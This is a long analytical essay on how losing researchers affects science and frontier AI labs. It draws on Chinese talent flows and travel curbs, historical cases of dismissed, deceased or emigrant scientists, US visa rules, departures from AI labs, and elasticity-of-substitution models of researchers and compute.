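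Surveys give conflicting results on whether Chinese doctoral students overseas plan to return home. Among 6,700 Chinese citizens who earned doctorates in the United States in the year to June 2024, four in five intended to stay. A 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas found that 59% planned to go home, up from 38% a year earlier. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but they are too different to prove it, because the second sampled LinkedIn users in several countries rather than new graduates in the United States. Neither survey was limited to AI, and the 535,600 students who returned to China from overseas in 2025 also came from all fields.

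The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. This ratio measures how few foreigners China attracts, despite a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. It doesn't show how many Chinese researchers return. The study classifies people by where they took their first degree, so a Chinese researcher who comes home counts as a Chinese researcher in China. The "opposite journey" is therefore more naturally that of an American who goes to work in China, although IANS took it to mean researchers who had moved from America back to China.

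### What one returnee can do

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, is one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who left. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers, and he did research at Google Brain and Meta. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, many American start-ups build on its models, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December 2026.

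Yang is 1% of the sample by headcount, but his effect on China's AI industry is much larger, because he could choose a company's direction, raise money on his reputation and hire people who had never worked abroad. A senior researcher at Google may be one of several hundred people whose judgement matters, but the same person in charge of research at a Chinese company decides how to use most of its compute and knows which ideas a leading lab has already tried.

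It is harder to say what would have happened without Yang. Investors were putting a lot of money into Chinese AI companies in 2023, and somebody else might have founded a similar one. DeepSeek reached the frontier under a founder who, by most accounts, never studied or worked abroad. Yang is also the most famous of the ten, and he isn't typical of them. Another founded a start-up, two took leading roles at big technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. At the North American average of 0.45 doctorates per professor a year, those five would together graduate about two PhDs a year, which is useful but a much smaller contribution than founding Moonshot.

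Tencent is a second, weaker example. It reports much more activity around its Hunyuan models since Yao arrived, but companies generally speak well of expensive hires, and Tencent was increasing its efforts anyway.

### Needing permission to leave

China has also begun to restrict which AI workers can travel abroad. DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports in March 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. At about the same time, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang were warning AI leaders not to visit the United States, though there was no official ban. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* gives their reported reasons: travellers might reveal technical information, or American authorities might detain them as leverage in negotiations.

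China then tightened its travel controls on AI staff. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites a Bloomberg report of 26 May 2026 that founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek faced travel restrictions. Some AI engineers had previously only had to report their trips, but the people now restricted need approval first. Tom's Hardware reports that officials chose them for their importance to China's AI ambitions, regardless of rank or employer, and that no public guidance explains who qualifies. Rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 also limit companies' freedom to send technical staff abroad. According to InfoCom, another rule lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving for months or years if those citizens break export controls in a way that threatens China's industrial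 or technological security.

The AI company Manus began in China but moved to Singapore in July 2025 and closed its Chinese business. When Meta later looked into buying it, Chinese authorities investigated the deal and reportedly barred the chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. Regulators objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and their data to Singapore. Another company, MiroMind, had arranged Japanese and Singaporean work visas for some of its Chinese researchers so they could use computing power overseas. It received an official warning in March 2026, and its founder has since banned sharing code between its Chinese and global operations.

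Other governments restrict particular kinds of work or travel more than they restrict leaving the country. A law Taiwan passed in 2022 requires people on government-funded critical technology projects to get approval before they travel to mainland China. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have needed a licence to help Chinese plants make advanced chips. Most American measures aimed at Chinese AI researchers, however, govern who may enter the United States.

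Travel limits probably keep some people in China, but they also give researchers abroad a reason not to go back. Someone with a job in California and a good offer from Beijing now has to consider that, if she accepts, she may not be able to move back or even travel to a conference abroad. Damien Ma thinks incentives retain talent much better than restrictions do. The restrictions will also make future conference samples harder to interpret. Authors don't have to attend NeurIPS to have a paper accepted, so a researcher without a passport still counts as retained by China.

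## What happened when research teams and fields lost people?

China limits researchers' travel on the assumption that losing them does lasting damage. Several countries, university departments and companies have lost many researchers at once, which could have slowed the work, stopped it or moved it elsewhere. The best evidence comes from losses unrelated to how the research was going. If a laboratory's best scientists resign because its money has run out, its output would have fallen even if they had stayed. Economists have therefore studied losses caused by persecution, sudden death and the collapse of a state.

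### The scientists Germany dismissed

In April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including university staff, who were "not of Aryan descent". More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers by 1941, according to *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013). Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, so researchers can compare them.

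Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used records from 1925 to 1938 to follow the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany. He found no sign that losing colleagues, even very good ones, made them less productive. Their productivity should have fallen if scientists learn a lot from colleagues who work nearby.

Students did suffer when their departments lost professors. *Quality matters* (Waldinger 2010) found that, among doctoral students in mathematics, a drop of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points.

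*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how the dismissals and the wartime bombing of universities affected whole departments. Losing 10% of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop persisted long-term, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05, and the department recovered.

The departments did much worse even though the people who stayed worked as well as before. Moser and colleagues point to Waldinger's explanation that the departments hired weaker people afterwards. Most of the loss was therefore work that the departments' lost members would have done, and it lasted because nobody as good replaced them.

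### What the emigrants did for American chemistry

Twenty-six of the dismissed chemists went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues used patents to measure the emigrants' influence, since chemists patent much of what they invent. They compared the 60 technology classes in which at least one emigrant had an American patent with the 106 others in which any of the 535 chemists had one. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the emigrants' classes relative to the others.

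The emigrants might have chosen subjects that were about to take off anyway, which would make 31% too high. Or they might have ended up in less promising ones because many American employers wouldn't hire Jews, which would make it too low. Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. To address both problems, the economists used the patent classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning careers in America. The estimate rose to 71%. It fell most when they allowed each class to follow its own earlier trend, so I would trust the direction more than the exact size.

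Most of the increase came from newcomers. Established American inventors did not become more productive, but the emigrants' subjects attracted people, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The emigrants brought part of Germany's chemistry to America, but Americans needed most of a decade to learn it. The emigrants' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, and the people who worked with those co-inventors were still unusually productive in the 1960s.

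### When a star scientist dies

When a scientist dies, their knowledge doesn't move to another team. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and compared their collaborators with similar scientists whose own star collaborators were still alive.

The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The average star had 47 collaborators in the data, so if they were all equally productive, their combined loss equalled the output of two to four of them, on top of the loss of the star's own work. Output fell more for collaborators who worked on subjects similar to the star's, but no more for those whose star had influence over research funding. The economists concluded that losing the star's ideas had hurt the collaborators more than losing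 the star's favours.

A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), studied the subfields of 452 star scientists who died and found that output recovered within five years. Papers by the stars' collaborators fell by 20.7%, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, enough to make up for the fall. Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had hardly worked on the subject before. These papers were more likely than usual to be highly cited, and they drew on newer research. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive.

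The outsiders who revived a dead star scientist's subject mostly worked elsewhere, so the field benefited but the star's own laboratory gained little.

### Soviet mathematicians, at home and in America

Soviet mathematicians had few contacts with the West until about 1990, when many suddenly became free to leave. George Borjas and Kirk Doran counted 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians and found that 1,051 moved abroad, including 336 to the United States. Those who went to the United States had been far more productive than those who stayed.

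*Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) studied the mathematicians left behind. Jewish mathematicians had a stronger reason to leave, so the study used their share of each mathematician's topic, department and co-authors to predict how many of these peers each one would lose. When an extra 10% of the people working on a topic left, those who remained in it published about 7% more papers a year. Losing colleagues from the same department had no consistent effect. The exception was the 5% of mathematicians with the best collaborators, who published 8% fewer papers for every 10% of their collaborators who emigrated.

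A simple model shows how the people who stay can gain. In the model, a field's output depends on the number of mathematicians and on resources such as posts and journal pages. The resources' share of the contribution is s, and φ measures how much each mathematician benefits from other people's ideas. If the number of mathematicians changes by a proportion m and resources stay fixed, the output of one more mathematician changes by (φ − s) × m.

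With made-up values of s = 0.4 and φ = 0.2, losing 10% of the mathematicians changes the output of each one who remains by (0.2 − 0.4) × (−0.1), a gain of 2%. Each has fewer ideas to draw on, but the reduced competition for posts and pages has a larger effect. The field's total output still falls by about 8%. If the government also cuts the resources by 10%, the 2% gain becomes a 2% loss, because competition no longer eases and only the loss of ideas affects output.

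The same model predicts that emigrants will harm researchers already working in the country that receives them. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), found that Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published less after the emigrants arrived, and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The emigrants' own papers roughly made up for the lost output. The share of American citations going to Soviet research about tripled, so ideas certainly travelled, but there is no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

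Newcomers had opposite effects on chemistry after 1933 and mathematics after 1990. Moser and colleagues suggest that this is because journal space and academic jobs in mathematics were fixed in the short run. New American mathematics PhDs already faced 12% unemployment in 1991. Chemistry, by contrast, could attract new inventors. Newcomers seem to add most where the resources they need can grow with them.

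### Could a skill disappear altogether?

None of these fields came close to losing a skill completely, but Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi thought it could happen to nuclear weapons design. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent much of the work.

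Mackenzie and Spinardi set out the evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the original. By the 1990s the American weapons laboratories had simulation programs with up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that these didn't replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking fast.

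It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet delay came from missing skills, because producing plutonium in a country ruined by war was an enormous job. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside dismantling its materials and institutions.

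A skill would disappear only if nearly everyone who had it stopped using it and taught nobody, probably for many years. A lab losing half its staff to competitors wouldn't have this effect, because those people would keep doing the work and train others.

### When a country keeps researchers out

Immigration limits can also stop a lab from hiring people in the first place. The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. Employers apply for it on a worker's behalf, and it lasts three years and can be renewed once. The government caps the number of new visas for private companies each year, but universities and non-profit research laboratories are exempt. The cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year.

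Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, asked what American multinationals did when they couldn't get visas for foreign workers. Companies must file a labour application for each foreign worker before they can petition for a visa. Glennon compared these applications with the visas each company received to measure how many workers it had to do without, then looked at employment in its foreign branches.

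In an earlier version, Glennon (2019) isolated the effect of the limits in two ways. One used the 2004 cut, which hurt companies that relied heavily on the visa much more than others. The other used years when applications exceeded the cap and the government held a lottery, so luck decided which companies went short. Both showed that affected companies hired more people at their existing foreign branches and opened branches in new countries, mainly in China, India and Canada. The effect was strongest among companies that did a lot of research and sold services they could provide from anywhere.

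For every 100 visas the US government refused them, multinationals hired about 40 people abroad on average, and the most international companies hired about 90. The remaining jobs may have gone to people already in the United States, or companies may have left them unfilled. These figures measure jobs, not research results, and a start-up with no foreign branch has fewer options than any company in the study.

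The large AI companies are well placed to do the same. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in several countries. Someone in Zurich can start an experiment on a cluster in Texas, but she can't easily sit next to a colleague in another office who has rescued ten failing runs. A lab that spreads its staff across time zones may therefore train beginners more slowly.

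### The American visa changes of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with many new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. A rule that took effect in February 2026 gives a job in the highest of four wage levels four entries in the H-1B lottery and a job in the lowest level one entry.

Both changes are easier on frontier labs than on most employers. For the technical staff in Anthropic's visa filings, the payment would equal about 75% of first-year base pay for the lowest-paid and about 7% for the highest-paid. The new lottery favours the labs because they pay high salaries. Start-ups and people early in their careers probably lose the most.

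Nobody seems to have measured the payment's effect on where AI research is done, and a study like Glennon's would need several years of data on foreign branches. The existing figures are suggestive at best. America's net gain of AI authors and inventors was already small in 2025, and new doctoral enrollments in computing fell that autumn. But the payment did not exist for most of that year, and universities were also worried about their federal funding. Based on the earlier period, the best forecast for now is that large companies will move some of the jobs abroad and smaller ones will mostly go without the workers.

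### Departures from AI labs

No economist has studied a frontier lab that lost people in the way Waldinger studied German departments. Most of what is known about these losses comes from company announcements and the press.

| Lab and period | Who left | What the lab released next | Where the leavers went |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late 2020 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and other people behind GPT-3 | Codex (2021), ChatGPT (2022), GPT-4 (2023) | Anthropic |
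| OpenAI, November 2023 | Almost nobody, though more than 700 threatened to | GPT-4o and o1 (2024) | – |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Mira Murati | o3 and GPT-5 (2025) | Safe Superintelligence, Anthropic, Thinking Machines |
| Meta, 2025 | Joelle Pineau, Yann LeCun | Muse Spark (2026) | Cohere, AMI Labs |
| xAI, 2025 and 2026 | Most of the co-founders | Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 (2025) | OpenAI, Math Inc. and others |
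| Google DeepMind, 2025 and 2026 | Noam Shazeer, John Jumper, David Silver | Gemini 3 (2025), Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Ineffable Intelligence |

Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had released GPT-3 15 months after GPT-2, but took another 34 months to release GPT-4. The longer gap is weak evidence that the departures slowed OpenAI, because GPT-4 was a much larger project, OpenAI held it back for months after pretraining, and the company released other important products in between.

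Anthropic released its first public model, Claude, in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4 and about 27 months after OpenAI announced Amodei's departure. Anthropic had an early version ready in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. So a group that left a leading lab with its know-how, but without its code or computers, took roughly a year and a half to two years to build a comparable model and become a second frontier lab.

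OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. The board took him back in less than a week, and the mass departure didn't happen. The episode shows that the staff had a lot of power, but it provides very little evidence of how their leaving would have affected the research. Their move would have been an unusual test anyway, because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had rights to much of its technology, so they could have resumed work much faster there than at a normal competitor.

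Many senior people left more gradually over the following year. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Murati, the chief technology officer, left in the month OpenAI released o1. She founded Thinking Machines, and Schulman joined her there after a few months at Anthropic. OpenAI kept releasing strong models, but it was also hiring quickly, and its staff has grown about fivefold since the letter.

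Thinking Machines was more exposed, because losing two founders must be much harder on a small company than on OpenAI. The two co-founders who had returned to OpenAI by January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, soon moved again. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists Zoph as going to Google DeepMind and Metz to Meta.

**Meta.** Of the 14 people who wrote Meta's first Llama paper, 11 had left the company by May 2025. Two of them co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and it released its first model five months later. Meta also lost Pineau, who ran its fundamental AI research group, and LeCun, its chief AI scientist. But it hired more AI talent than any other company in the industry. Keenable counts 50 moves between seven frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026, and 26 of them were to Meta.

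Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many people in April 2025, before the hiring began, and its next major model, Muse Spark, came out a year later. By then, Meta had changed its staff, leaders and research plans all at once, so nobody can say how much the new hires or the departures affected Muse Spark's quality.

**xAI.** Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others, and by the spring of 2026 nearly all of the 11 had left. Only some of them took their know-how to a direct competitor. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI, but Igor Babuschkin started an investment firm, and Christian Szegedy founded Math Inc., which builds AI for computer-checked proofs. xAI kept releasing new versions of its model, Grok, which it trained on one of the world's largest computing clusters. This is probably the clearest sign that a lab can keep going after losing most of its founders, though it doesn't show how good Grok would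 have been if they had stayed.

**Google DeepMind.** The heaviest losses are very recent. Keenable lists six people who went to Anthropic, four of them in June 2026 alone. AI-written profiles from the forecasting company FutureSearch list four senior Google people as founders of a new lab, Discovery Loop: Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They also list David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, as the head of Ineffable Intelligence. Some details in these profiles may be wrong, but these are among the best-known people in the field.

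Gemini 3 was a strong model when it came out in November 2025, a few months after Meta hired a group of Google DeepMind's researchers, but much of the work on it must have been done before they left. Any effect of the 2026 departures would appear in models released in 2027. FutureSearch expects garden leave to keep some of the leavers' future colleagues from joining them before then.

### Why these cases can't isolate the effect

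A model that a lab releases six months after researchers leave mostly reflects work done before they left. By the time a later model comes out, the lab has more chips, its competitors have published new ideas, and it has replaced the people who left, so the effect of their departure is hard to measure. A lab that loses 5% of its researchers and doubles its compute will probably still seem to be speeding up.

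People also leave because of the work itself, as when a project fails or a competitor seems to have better ideas, so a lab's trouble can cause departures as well as result from them. The Nazi dismissals and the sudden deaths avoid this problem because their cause lay outside the laboratory. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, describes a case where the effect of departures is harder to isolate. After the Russian invasion, Ukrainian scientists' output of papers fell by about 10%, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. But 22% of top universities had also suffered physical damage, and joint work with Russian scientists fell by more than 40%.

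Comparing one lab with another doesn't solve this either, because people who leave one lab often join the other. If a departure slows lab A by 3% and speeds up lab B by 3%, the gap between their speeds grows by 6 percentage points, even though the industry as a whole moves at the same speed as before.

The labs could get better evidence from their own records. When several of a company's recruits enter the same visa lottery, chance determines which of them can start work in California, so the company could compare the teams that got their recruit with the teams that didn't. The samples would be small, and the companies have little reason to publish the results.

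### What carries over to AI

The studies of star scientists suggest that losing a researcher hurts her closest collaborators most, especially those who depended on her for ideas. That should apply to AI, since a lab's most valuable methods often come from small groups. But the second study of star deaths includes a warning against applying it to "big science" such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do nearly all the work because equipment costs so much. Frontier AI is much more like particle physics than like a typical biology laboratory. Outsiders in biology could enter a subject after its leading figure died, but an outsider with a better idea for training a frontier model still needs somebody to pay for the training run.

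Compute also makes the comparison between bombs and brains less useful. Waldinger's finding that people mattered more than buildings comes from the 1930s and 1940s, when a mathematician needed a desk and a library, and even a physicist's equipment was fairly cheap. A frontier lab spends far more on compute than German departments spent on equipment, so losing 10% of its chips would probably hurt it much more than losing 10% of their buildings hurt them. The people who stay at a lab may also gain when colleagues leave, as Soviet mathematicians did, because there are more resources for each of them, in this case chips.

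The biggest difference between the German departments and AI labs is how quickly they can replace people. The German departments did badly for decades because they hired weaker scientists after the dismissals. A rich AI company can hire an experienced person from a competitor within weeks, at least in California. But if many people left the industry altogether, or a government kept them out, labs couldn't all fill their gaps by hiring from one another.

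They would then have to train replacements, and Waldinger found some of the clearest harm in training. The students he studied had worse careers because the people who should have taught them were gone. Labs that already hire few beginners might not notice a loss like that for several years, because experienced staff would keep current projects going.

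## How much would losing researchers slow frontier AI now?

A frontier lab that loses researchers keeps its chips, so the damage depends largely on how well compute can make up for the people who left. Economists' standard formula for this kind of question gives a fairly clear answer when a few researchers leave and a very unclear one when most do.

### Researchers and compute

Let L be the number of researchers at a lab and K the compute they use for experiments, both as a fraction of today's level, so that L = K = 1 today. Research output Y is then:

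Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab minimizing its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L). The halves in the original formula weight the two inputs equally, so at today's levels a 1% change in researchers has the same effect as a 1% change in compute.

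Suppose half the researchers leave, compute stays the same and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(½ + ½ × 2) = 0.67, so the lab keeps 67% of its output.

| Researchers who leave | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 73% | 71% | 67% |
| 90% | 43% | 32% | 18% |

The elasticity makes almost no difference in the top row because the effect of a small loss depends on the weights. With equal weights, losing the first 1% of researchers reduces output by about 0.5%, whatever σ is. The elasticity matters more as losses grow. Once half the staff have gone, losing another 1% of those who remain reduces output by 0.67% if σ is 0.5, because too few people are left to make good use of the chips. If σ is 2, the reduction is 0.41%, because the lab has found ways to use chips instead. People who disagree about the elasticity can therefore still agree about the effect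 of 5% of the staff resigning.

The weights on researchers and compute deserve more attention than they usually get. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team guessed that the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. If σ is 1, and ten times as much of both inputs would give ten times the output, then ten times the researchers alone would only double output, which implies a weight on people of about 0.3.

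A survey of OpenAI's staff implies a slightly higher figure. For *Research acceleration*, a report on its own use of AI, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If those two losses would hurt equally, the weight on people is about 0.41 (0.6^0.41 ≈ 0.7^0.59). But staff may have imagined giving up their least useful colleagues, which would make people look less important than they are.

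Spending data leave the weight on researchers uncertain. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which also gives a weight of 0.41. Using Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for all research and development compute that year lowers the weight to 0.12. With a weight of 0.3 and σ at 1, a lab that lost half its researchers would keep 81% of its output, and one that lost 90% would keep 50%. The equal weights in the table may therefore overstate the damage.

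AI models get better partly because labs train them on more compute, so a fall in research output slows progress by a smaller percentage. If half of each year's progress comes from larger training runs, a 29% fall in research output slows overall progress by about 15%.

### Why the estimates of the elasticity disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier labs. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. σ was 2.58 when they measured compute as total calculation, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes, but −0.10 when they measured it as the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size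 of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that people and experiments can't replace each other at all.

The two results come from the same budgets. Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. Suppose the price of a calculation halves while compute's share of a lab's budget rises from a half to three quarters. The lab is spending a larger share on something that got cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But if the frontier model has also become ten times as large, an experiment at that scale now costs five times as much. The lab is then spending a larger share on something that got more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

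The estimates of σ give very different results when put into the formula with equal weights. At σ = 2.58, a lab that lost half its researchers would keep 73% of its output, and one that lost nine in ten would keep 46%. At σ = 0, the first would keep 50% and the second 10%. The σ = 0 figures assume that people and chips are in exact balance today. A lab with more researchers than its chips can keep busy could lose the surplus without losing any output.

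The data are weak, as Whitfill and Wu say. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, so the second estimate measures how people replace those experiments using data in which their number never varies. Denain and Wu's later estimate, that OpenAI's final training runs took under 10% of its research and development compute in 2024, is hard to reconcile with that ratio. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The headcounts also include salespeople, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

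The estimate of 2.58, which implies substitutes, is sensitive to the choice of method and data. It fell to 0.89 when compute prices were calculated differently, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. With only the data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The other estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

Researchers' work suggests that the truth lies between the two, since labs can't avoid some large experiments but people can save compute. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers described how a lab with plentiful labour could catch subtle bugs before a run, watch experiments constantly and stop the bad ones early, and favour ideas that don't need large tests. A lab that lost people would do less of this and waste more compute.

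The researchers Forethought interviewed thought abundant AI labour might speed up progress by between 2 and 20 times, though they stressed how unsure they were. When people and compute are complements, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, even infinite labour could only double output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83, where the limit is 32 times. So anyone who expects a tenfold speed-up from labour alone must think σ is well above 0.5, or that people have a much larger weight than compute.

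More recent theory hasn't narrowed the range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks in AI research are complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, training compute and data as four separate possible bottlenecks, depending on how strongly each complements the others.

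### It matters who leaves

The formula treats all researchers as identical. If ten of a lab's 1,000 researchers each did as much useful work as 20 ordinary colleagues, losing those ten would cut the lab's research labour by 17%, compared with about 1% for ten people chosen at random. With σ at 1 and equal weights, losing the top ten would reduce the lab's output by about 9%.

The loss is much smaller if the lab can replace them. If it finds ten people who each do the work of 15 ordinary researchers, output falls by only about 2%, because the lab loses just the difference between its former stars and their replacements. High pay doesn't show how big that difference is, since the superstar effect can lead to much higher pay for someone who is only slightly better.

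A lab's loss can be very different from the field's, though. Suppose a star retires from AI, her lab hires a replacement from a rival, the rival hires from a third lab, and the third lab hires a physicist who has never trained a large model. The first two labs each lose only the small gap between two experienced people. But the field as a whole has replaced a star with a beginner, and it loses the full difference between them until the physicist has learned the job. If the star had moved to the rival instead, the field would have lost very little.

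Losing researchers slows a lab less when they would have duplicated each other's work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat research as picking apples from a tree. Researchers find the remaining apples at a constant proportional rate r, so the share found after effort x is 1 − e^(−rx). Suppose 100 researchers would find 95% of the ideas in an area in a year. Fifty would find 78%, so losing half the team means finding only 18% fewer ideas. In a new area where the 100 would have found just 10%, fifty would find about 5%, so losing half the team means finding almost half as many ideas. By this reasoning, a lab loses the least progress when people leave subjects it has already searched thoroughly.

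The calculation assumes that researchers search independently. Epoch AI points out that people can coordinate and that they think differently, so their work may overlap less than the calculation implies.

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how many specific people would have to leave to slow the whole field substantially. The most explicit attempt may be a comment on an internet forum. The commenter started from a rough projection of 25,000 staff at the three largest American labs, assumed that the top 1% matter far more than the rest, and guessed that losing about 100 people would halve the pace, with a range of 25 to 1,000. The commenter also said they had no relevant knowledge.

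The formula gives a way to check the guess. With equal weights, halving output requires losing about two thirds of research labour if σ is 0.5, three quarters if it is 1 and five sixths if it is 2. So 100 people could halve the pace only if they did at least two thirds of the research at all three companies and nobody could replace them. That seems very unlikely, except perhaps for a few months after a sudden departure. Naveen Rao's figure of fewer than 1,000 people doesn't help, because it is an estimate of how many people can build a frontier model, not how many of them the field could do without.

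### A company with fewer, slower staff

Another approach is to imagine a much weaker company. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three companies with the same compute. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, with about 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none of them better than NormalCorp's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp, which represents a lab whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as humans, has 200,000, all as good as the best people alive, and 50 years.

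Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time SlowCorp takes, or less. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that many fast AI researchers would barely speed up progress has to explain why having fewer, slower researchers would slow it so much.

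Researchers in a large team get in one another's way, so Greenblatt counts SlowCorp's fivefold cut in staff as roughly a threefold cut in labour (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1). SlowCorp also has a fiftieth of the time, which makes the total cut about 154-fold. With equal weights in the formula, SlowCorp's output would be about 1/12 of NormalCorp's if the elasticity σ is 1, close to Greenblatt's guess, and 1/78 if σ is 0.5. AutomatedCorp would be nearly 13 times as fast as NormalCorp if σ is 1 and less than twice as fast if σ is 0.5. Greenblatt's intuitions therefore fit an elasticity of about 1 or a little higher.

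Most of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from having a week instead of a year. If it had lost only researchers, the formula with σ = 1 would give it 57% of NormalCorp's output, without accounting for the lower quality of the researchers who stayed.

The obvious objection is that labs have already adjusted their staff and chips to each other. Similarly, cutting a farm's water a hundredfold would ruin the harvest, but a hundred times more water wouldn't help much. Greenblatt raises this objection himself and replies that compute for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, so the field can't depend on one narrow ratio of people to chips. Critics answer that the number of near-frontier experiments matters and has grown far less. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point, and the thought experiment can't resolve it.

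### Refusals and strikes

Some people hope that researchers who think frontier AI is too dangerous could slow it by refusing to work on it. Suppose 5% of the researchers at all frontier labs stopped for a year and nobody replaced them. With σ at 1 and equal weights, research output would fall by 2.5%, a delay of about nine days. If 30% stopped, output would fall by 16%, a delay of two months. If the labs replaced that 30% after three months with people four fifths as good, the delay would be about three weeks.

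A strike across the industry could slow frontier AI more than this. It would be harder to absorb than ordinary resignations, because labs couldn't hire from one another and the people who could train replacements would be on strike. It can take only days for nearly everyone at a lab to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in a 2023 letter. A strike could also strengthen managers who already want to go slower, such as Dario Amodei, who called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

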